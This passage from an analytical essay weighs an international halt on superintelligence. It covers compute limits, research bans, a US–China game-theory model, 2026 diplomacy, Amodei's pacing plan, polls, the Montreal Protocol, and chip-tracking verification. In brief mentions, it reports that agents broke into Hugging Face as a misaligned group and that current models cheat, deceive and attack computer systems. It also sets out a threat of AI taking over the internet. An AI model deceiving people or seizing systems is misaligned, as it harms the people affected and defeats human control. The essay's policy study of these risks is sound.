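Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate it at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). For each rate, the table shows how much compute the methods available when the ban began would need to match a run at the 10²⁴ limit.

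| Years after the ban begins | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 10²⁶ after about four years and two months at the threefold rate, or just over two and a half years at the sixfold rate. Matching a Claude model that used less than 10²⁶ would take less time. So a company that obeyed the original limit could probably train something like the leading models of 2026 within a few years.

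Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI's abilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This is a problem for anyone who bases limits on estimates of past models, and a 2025 US Senate bill has this problem. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines advanced AI as AI that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Congress would have to approve a new rule from the Secretary of Energy to change that definition. If the bill were law, its definition would miss most of the Claude models released this year.

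Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. To keep it equally strict for four years at the threefold rate, they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, close to the level where the MIRI draft begins monitoring. They would also have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one, the capacity of a good home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

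The draft does allow quick changes. A technical body would test new models and update the limits, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. Quick changes would help for a few years at most, because each cut to the limits brings more people under the rules.

Methods would probably improve more slowly during a halt if the treaty took away most of the compute used for AI research. Companies discover better methods partly by running large numbers of experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the size of the slowdown is hard to estimate, and a drafter who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

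### Does the line have to be exact?

Some critics think any such line is hopeless. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, and Joel Pitt argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that no rule can separate narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, from the early stages of AGI. Governments won't ban all narrow AI, because it is useful almost everywhere, and if early AGI looks much the same, they can't ban it separately.

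The history of language models supports them. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's leading models, as a better way to translate between languages. A regulator looking for early AGI that year would have had little reason to pick out a translation program.

Supporters of a ban can reply that the law can limit something measurable that usually goes with AGI, without having to identify AGI itself. Drivers differ in how well they tolerate alcohol, but a fixed blood alcohol limit still prevents many accidents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which MIRI lists among its precedents, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, though a 149-kiloton test is hardly safer than a 151-kiloton one. The law can limit training compute in the same way because the strongest general-purpose models have used enormous amounts of it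 and most narrow systems use far less.

If a proxy like this blocks a harmless project, people lose that project's benefits, but if it lets a dangerous model through, the result might be irreversible. That is a good reason to start with a strict limit, and it makes erosion of the limit a much more serious problem than inexactness. The MIRI draft would reduce the loss from blocked projects by letting the technical body authorise specialised training, in medicine for instance. Officials would then have to make the kind of judgement that Goertzel and Pitt thought impossible, but only about projects that had asked for permission.

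Goertzel and Pitt's objection is therefore weak against a compute limit in its first few years, but much stronger against a rule about research, because research has no measure comparable to FLOP.

### Banning research

The MIRI draft would restrict research into distributed training (which spreads a run across many places, making it harder to detect), better AI chips, and ways of making them. It would also restrict methods that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs. The technical body would review some of this work and forbid the rest. Signatories would have to stop people in their territory from doing the forbidden work or sharing its results.

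Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it necessary here mainly because steady improvement in methods would gradually weaken the limit on training compute. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate, and another such jump might come with little warning. Someone might even find an approach to AI that needs far less computing than current methods, and tracking chips would then achieve very little.

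They expect the ban to affect few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to this kind of research. Governments could interview them, protect those who report violations and fund other work for them. The International Science and Technology Center similarly gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful projects. As a legal precedent for keeping ideas secret, the draft cites America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its "born secret" doctrine, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

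The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1946 the US government controlled nearly all the relevant American research, and few people elsewhere could do it. Machine learning is now a standard university subject across the world, and most of its basic methods are public. A research ban could slow new discoveries, but governments can't recall those already published.

The rule is also vague where researchers would most need it to be clear. They often cannot know in advance whether an idea will "significantly increase" a model's abilities, and the same trick that makes a general-purpose model cheaper to train may do the same for a model that reads X-rays. Cautious universities would probably avoid much of the permitted research near the forbidden topics, and a government that wanted to silence particular scientists could use the law against them.

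A research ban could also obstruct alignment research, which is mostly machine-learning research and often makes models more useful as well as safer. For example, safety researchers did much to develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which then helped turn language models into popular products. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether the next such technique was safety research or forbidden progress.

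Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how long the halt has to last. Chip controls and a falling compute limit could probably sustain a halt of a year or two, but they could not sustain one lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues want to be ready for. At the threefold rate, ten years of progress would cut the necessary compute by a factor of nearly 60,000. A long halt would therefore require some restriction on research.

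**Research by AI.** The British bill would make automated AI research a crime with the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence, but would leave human researchers much freer. Casar has said that the US bill also targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves.

This rule is easier to defend than a ban on ideas because it restricts what companies do with their machines. It also addresses a weakness in the MIRI draft. Interviewing a few thousand experts makes sense only while human experts do most of the research, and coding agents already have a large role in AI engineering.

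But the wording of the British bill leaves a wide gap. AI research counts as automated only if the AI influences the objectives, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company might comply by having an employee approve each of the AI's plans. The bill's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such wording. Adding it there would close part of the gap, although inspectors would still have to judge whether employees understood the plans they approved.

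### Banning superintelligence but allowing AGI

Campaigners and politicians mostly call for a ban on superintelligence, not AGI. There are good reasons to leave AGI out. It could do an enormous amount of useful work, and a system only as clever as people might be much easier to contain. Many people who would never support a ban on AGI might also support a ban on superintelligence if they thought nobody could control it.

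AI research is cognitive work, so an AI that performs about as well as humans at all such work can do AI research about as well as human researchers can. Its owner could also run thousands of copies day and night. For this reason, Scher and colleagues, who aim to prevent superintelligence, want to stop before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. In practice, that probably means stopping before anyone builds AGI at all.

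A compromise would let companies build AGI but forbid them to use it for AI research. Governments would then have to check how people use the models, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive than controls on training. Governments would also have to enforce the rule against everyone who had a copy, including anyone who had stolen one.

The faster AGI would lead to superintelligence, the earlier a ban has to stop developers to be safe. If Thorstad and other sceptics of runaway self-improvement are right, the transition might take decades, and governments could allow AGI, watch what happened and tighten the rules if necessary. If it took months, governments would have only that long to notice and respond, and a company or state that wanted to cheat could use AGI to help it.

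Banning superintelligence while allowing AGI is a coherent goal, but such a rule is safe only if progress after AGI is slow. Both bills include safeguards in case it isn't. The British bill would restrict dangerous skills and automated research, which would make AGI very hard to build legally. The American bill would pause advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules, after which a company could develop and release AGI with the department's approval.

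## Whether rival states would join

Even a well-drafted ban would fail if a country able to build superintelligence stayed outside it. The United States and China matter most, because their companies make the strongest models, and each government has reason to fear that the other would use a halt to get ahead. How hard that fear is to overcome depends on how dangerous each government thinks superintelligence would be.

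### A two-country game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the connection clear. Suppose two countries each decide whether to halt or to race. A country gains 10 if it is first to build a superintelligence that stays under control, and loses 10 if it is second. Both lose 100 in a catastrophe, and both get 0 if they both halt. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

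Let *p* be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. A country that races while its rival halts will on average get

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*

This beats the 0 it would get from a joint halt only if *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The rival that halted gets −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is −10 − 90*p*. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is still *p*, then the possible gain from winning and loss from losing cancel out, and each country gets −100*p*.

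| What a country gets on average | Risk of catastrophe 5% | Risk of catastrophe 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival halts | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| It halts and its rival races | −14.5 | −28 |

At a 5% risk, a country does better by racing, whether its rival races or halts. Both therefore race and end up with −5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both halted. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and a promise to halt means little because each side would gain by breaking it. An agreement would need penalties large enough to make halting the better choice.

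At a 20% risk, racing against a halted rival has a negative expected payoff, so each country would rather halt if the other does. But if the other races, racing too (−20) is still better than halting (−28). This is an *assurance game*, in which each side will halt if it trusts the other to halt. Inspections can provide that trust.

A country needs less trust in its rival as the danger rises. With these payoffs, halting is the better choice if the chance that the rival also halts is more than (1 − *p*) / 10*p*. A country that puts the risk at 10% would have to be more than 90% sure that its rival will halt. At a 20% risk it would need to be more than 40% sure, and at 50% more than 10% sure.

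Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is so great that hardly any government that understood it would want to race. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a supplement to their book, they grant that a reckless state might try its luck if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its maker great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they reply that the real odds are far worse. If the risk is 95%, the game supports them, because even the sole racer expects to lose almost everything. But the median expert's estimate of the risk this century was 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. The first is just above the 1-in-11 line and the second is well below it. Most governments that relied on such estimates would not find it obvious whether to race.

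### What the game leaves out

The risk a state would accept also rises with the value of winning. If being first were worth 50, racing against a rival that had halted would be the better choice at any risk below one in three. A government that believes superintelligence would decide which country runs the world will accept much more danger than one that expects a brief commercial lead. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would soon cancel any lead. A lead might also provoke a war, since states have attacked rivals that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. Nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles, so both sides might think they would win.

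The two countries may also disagree about the risk. If one estimates it at 20% and the other at 5%, the first would like to halt, but it knows that the second would race anyway, so both race. Convincing one government of the danger therefore achieves little until the other is also convinced or can be made to halt anyway.

A joint halt probably isn't worth 0, because it would delay new medicines and economic growth. If each country counted that delay as a loss of 5, racing while its rival halted would be worthwhile up to a risk of about 14%. But the model assumes that two programmes are no more dangerous than one. If each had its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe, at risks above 10% a country would do best to halt whatever its rival did, since joining the race would nearly double the danger. Racing also encourages both sides to cut corners on safety, which would raise the risk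 further.

Finally, the model treats the countries as equals, and they aren't. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, it prefers a race to a joint halt when the risk of catastrophe is below about 5.7%. The country behind always prefers the joint halt. A lead therefore makes an agreement less attractive to the leader, whose consent matters most.

### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump's public statements fit that pattern. In September 2026, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States led China by a year or more and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others.

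The summit did produce two small agreements. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents. Despite its name, the dialogue is not a negotiation about machines that outmatch humans. Trump's administration now calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and Xi agreed to the term. Trump's promise to the UN to encourage superintelligence may also have been about AI in general.

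The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

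China sounds more willing. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At a UN Security Council meeting on September 23, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of AI governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency plans. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that countries should keep control of their own AI policy and not hand it to international organisations. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Politico, calls the two positions exact opposites.

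But China has asked for rules and a say in making them, rather than a halt. In a position paper sent to the UN in July, it called for a global system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large models. It also insisted that every country may choose its own AI development path and that nobody should hold a technological monopoly, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). Letting foreign inspectors stop a Chinese company's training run would be hard to reconcile with the first principle. The second is largely a complaint about American chip controls.

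China is also building its own institutions. In July it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier, a few days after the White House published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. The Business Times' *Waico* reports 29 signatories, none of them in the G7 or the European Union.

China's support for strict rules might be sincere, or it might be what any country that is behind would say. The game predicts this support in both cases, because the country behind gains more from a freeze. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could easily test China's sincerity by proposing inspections of both countries.

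### Britain and the United Nations

Other governments have moved faster than the two leaders. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will agree at a summit in Manchester a year from now. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

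- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, and sees no reliable evidence that current safety methods will work on much more capable systems. The compact would still not forbid anyone to build such systems. It would create habits of disclosure and inspection that a later ban would need. It requires less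 of Washington than a ban would, so it has a better, though still modest, chance there. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) cites Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Many governments at the UN General Assembly in September shared Burnham's worry. Twenty-two countries adopted a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Experts and executives asked the Security Council for practical steps. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's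 Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei had set out a larger plan on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up. Two things had changed his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet by infecting and controlling its computers.

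The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They would check the company's safety practices and its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
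2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify it.

Amodei rejected a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and attack computer systems, so researchers would have plenty to study during a pause. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

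Other industry leaders quickly agreed. Altman wrote that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to go on at full speed for much longer. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) mentions a cynical explanation, that Amodei was promoting Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. The commitment to outside evaluators gives some reason to doubt this, because it lets critics see inside.

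Campaigners for a ban object that pacing AI development would not stop it. Amodei agrees that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the UN debate, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing but asked governments to halt the most dangerous work, above all AI that improves itself. He also asked them to license AI companies and shut those that ignore basic safety rules out of their markets. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now and not wait for another warning.

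The disagreement is about what would happen at the end of the extra year or two. Pacing will have been enough if researchers have solved alignment by then. Otherwise, the companies will be closer to superintelligence and will still need to halt, with less time to arrange it. In the game, safety work that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would make everyone better off, but it would also turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which one side gains by racing while the other stops. Partial success could therefore make rivals less willing to stop.

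Amodei's plan also treats China as both partner and threat. His essay calls a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. Anthropic had taken the same position in May in *2028* (2026), which called it essential for America and its allies to stay ahead. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering" and that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects on more practical grounds that a loss of control would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that a system excluding much of the world would have trouble verifying anything.

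Amodei would probably answer that a lead lets democracies slow down without falling behind. That is true while the lead lasts, but this approach would require China to accept second place permanently, and in the game no player accepts second place if it can still race.

**The antitrust suit.** Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking American competition law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers treat the executives' public support for a slowdown as an illegal deal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman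 had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Public agreement alone is weak evidence of an antitrust violation, because American courts require proof that competitors made a deal. If they did, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, and refused to consider the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress or a treaty required the slowdown, because companies would then be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

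### Money, voters and Congress

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment and energy for them, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion. Many of these investments make sense only if AI keeps improving. A halt like the one in the MIRI draft would let companies continue selling their existing models, so the data centres would still have some value, but investors would get much lower returns.

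Stock markets have already reacted to threats milder than a halt. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fear that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. A government that announced a halt could expect a much larger fall, which would hurt pension funds and ordinary savers as well as technology companies. However, share prices would have less far to fall if investors already doubted the returns. Companies that spend mainly to keep up with one another might be relieved if a law stopped all of them at once.

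Voters are much less attached to rapid progress. Pollsters have asked about it in different ways, and the answers depend partly on the question:

- In January 2025, YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 60% were in favour. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the poll.
- In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two priorities. Keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, won 80%. Developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules, won 9%.
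- In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either not to be developed until it was proven safe and controllable or never to be developed, and that 5% favoured fast development without regulation.
- In 2026, 76% of Americans thought AI needed regulation and two-thirds were concerned about its rapid development, according to a poll that Ferguson (2026) cites in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Among Trump voters, 60% were worried and almost 80% wanted more regulation.

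Only the first of these polls asked about a ban alone. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe, and most of those who want regulation might be content with something like the Manchester Compact. None of the questions mentioned the downsides of stopping, and support would probably fall if they brought up pensions or a Chinese lead. Still, the results are lopsided and cross party lines. Some people also care enough to act. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, notes that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects, worth $156 billion.

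Whether politicians will act is less certain. By June, a campaign group backed by the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had raised over $125 million to oppose AI rules. Transformer's analysis of the midterms found that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, but that AI was the deciding issue in few races. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before then.

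Congress could restrict American companies if it had enough votes to override a veto, but it can't negotiate with China. That is the president's job, and a formal treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Until January 2029, American participation in an international halt therefore depends on Trump changing his mind. He might, because he is interested in deals with Xi and his objections are mostly about cost and keeping the lead. He has not given any sign of thinking that superintelligence might kill everyone, a belief that would give him a reason to support a halt despite those objections.

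### How rivals came to ban CFCs

Rivals have signed burdensome agreements before. Ferguson argues for a US–Chinese détente based on AI arms control, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both. But those agreements restrained governments and barely affected civilian industry. The best example of states agreeing to abolish a profitable commercial product is the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

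Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the layer over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, 24 countries, including the United States, signed a treaty to halve their use of the main CFCs, and the Soviet Union signed it that December. Members later strengthened the treaty into a complete phase-out, and by 2009 every member of the UN had joined.

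This was possible partly because the United States would have gained from acting alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country took part, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The costs were low because substitutes were within reach. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements.

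The treaty also changed the incentives of countries that hesitated. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries outside. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made the problem resemble an assurance game: once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too, since staying out meant losing access to members' markets. As concessions, the treaty let the Soviet Union finish factories it had already planned and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out until the members set up a fund in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs, and both joined within about two years.

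Most of these conditions don't hold for AI. No country can protect itself for long by halting alone. No substitute would let companies keep selling ever more capable general-purpose AI without the danger. The AI industry has committed trillions of dollars, whereas CFCs were a small part of their makers' business. And both superpowers trusted the instruments that detected ozone loss, but nobody has an instrument for measuring the chance that a future AI escapes control.

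That last difference is smaller than it looks, because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole when the countries signed in 1987. The proof came over the following months, and the members tightened the limits in response. Governments can agree on a modest restriction before the evidence is complete, provided they also agree on how to tighten it. The MIRI draft's adjustable limits and Burnham's compact could both work this way.

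Trade pressure is the part of the Montreal model that might transfer best. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and most countries have to import them. A group led by the United States and China could refuse to sell chips, or access to powerful models, to any country that would not accept inspections, and most would probably give in, as holdouts did over CFCs. Aguirre's call to exclude unsafe companies from national markets relies on the same mechanism. But trade pressure works only on countries that need what the group sells. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, and according to Bessent, China is buying few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it builds its own supply. Trade pressure therefore could not make the United States and China agree to a ban, though it could bring in nearly every other country once they had.

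## Checking that nobody cheats

The United States and China would each need to know that the other had stopped developing AGI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, warns that the political chances of an AI agreement can depend on whether its members can check one another. Most plans for doing so start with chips, because they are made in factories, use power and give off heat. That makes them easier to track than data or ideas, which anyone can copy in seconds.

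Inspectors would count new chips at the factories, find the ones already sold, have the owners move them to declared sites, and confirm what the chips are used for there. They would also have to monitor researchers, because better methods would let cheaters build AGI with fewer chips.

### Counting new chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, lists the bottlenecks in making advanced AI chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory. Inspectors at these factories would record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to the site that installs it. If the factories shipped 100,000 chips and the declared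 sites received 98,000, the inspectors would need an explanation for the other 2,000.

Chips could still go missing on the way, and small losses matter more as dangerous work requires fewer chips. A country might also refuse to open its factories. Koopmanschap and Barten would stop production at any factory that inspectors can't track, which could include China's own. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide, though this may change if less advanced chips become good enough.

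Getting countries to agree to inspections is harder than doing the counting. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would want something in return for letting American and Chinese inspectors into their most valuable factories.

### Finding the chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use data that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20.2 million. Researchers working from public sources have traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace most of these too, leaving perhaps a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. Inspectors would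 also need to know where the chips are. The researchers who traced the owners had located the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, although they were looking only for the largest sites.

Governments could do better than outsiders because they can demand sales records. The best-known estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text. Most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia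 and TSMC.

A government that saw the agreement coming might start hiding chips early. The group's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal and faces competent American enforcement. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% range, so the group allows a one-in-ten chance of a larger diversion. The group expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of chips, which is close to the top of this range.

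A small percentage of the world's AI compute can still be a lot. In the discussion of *Plan A*, the group's list of open research problems, one reader quotes the supplement's median for a secret project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. That is under 1% of the roughly 200 million that the scenario expects the world to have at the start of 2029, but about three-quarters of all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

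These are modelled guesses, and the group admits that its members had different intuitions about them. The best real-world check is chip smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many got through anyway. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, approached the number from two sides:

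- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers assumed that the authorities and journalists catch about a quarter of the total, a rate they took partly from tax evasion and corporate fraud. After a discount for false or exaggerated allegations, this gave about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Reporters counted the dealers and asked how much they sold. Multiplying the two, and adding chips that never pass through a dealer, gave about 700,000.

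Together, the two methods give a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Futures Project. Smugglers had years to work, China had no duty to report the smuggled chips, and selling them there is legal. Under a treaty, China would have to declare them like any others. But Epoch AI's range spans about 6% of the world's compute in 2025, which is a problem for any treaty. If China declared a total, American officials using this evidence could miss a shortfall far larger than 1.5%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also finds that estimates of China's stock vary widely, and recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that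 American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help.

Friedman disputes supporters' claim that such a system would be "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the people who settle disputes. His objection is strongest against the first declaration, because all later counting starts from it. He also doubts that two rival governments could account for about 99% of the world's AI compute within about three years.

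### What a hidden project could do

Hidden chips are dangerous only if there are enough of them to make substantial progress on AI. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion (the stage at which AI rapidly improves AI) takes six times as long with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

If each further tenfold cut in compute also made a project six times slower, a project with *r* times less compute would be slower by a factor of about *r*^0.78, where 0.78 is the base-10 logarithm of 6.

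| Compute compared with a leading company | Central estimate | With the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 6 times slower | 3.5 to 8 |
| 30 times less | 14 times slower | 6 to 22 |
| 100 times less | 36 times slower | 12 to 64 |

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden Chinese project to have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a leading company one year would take the hidden project about 14 years, which fits Alexander's report that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group gives the project roughly a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts by 2040 without being caught.

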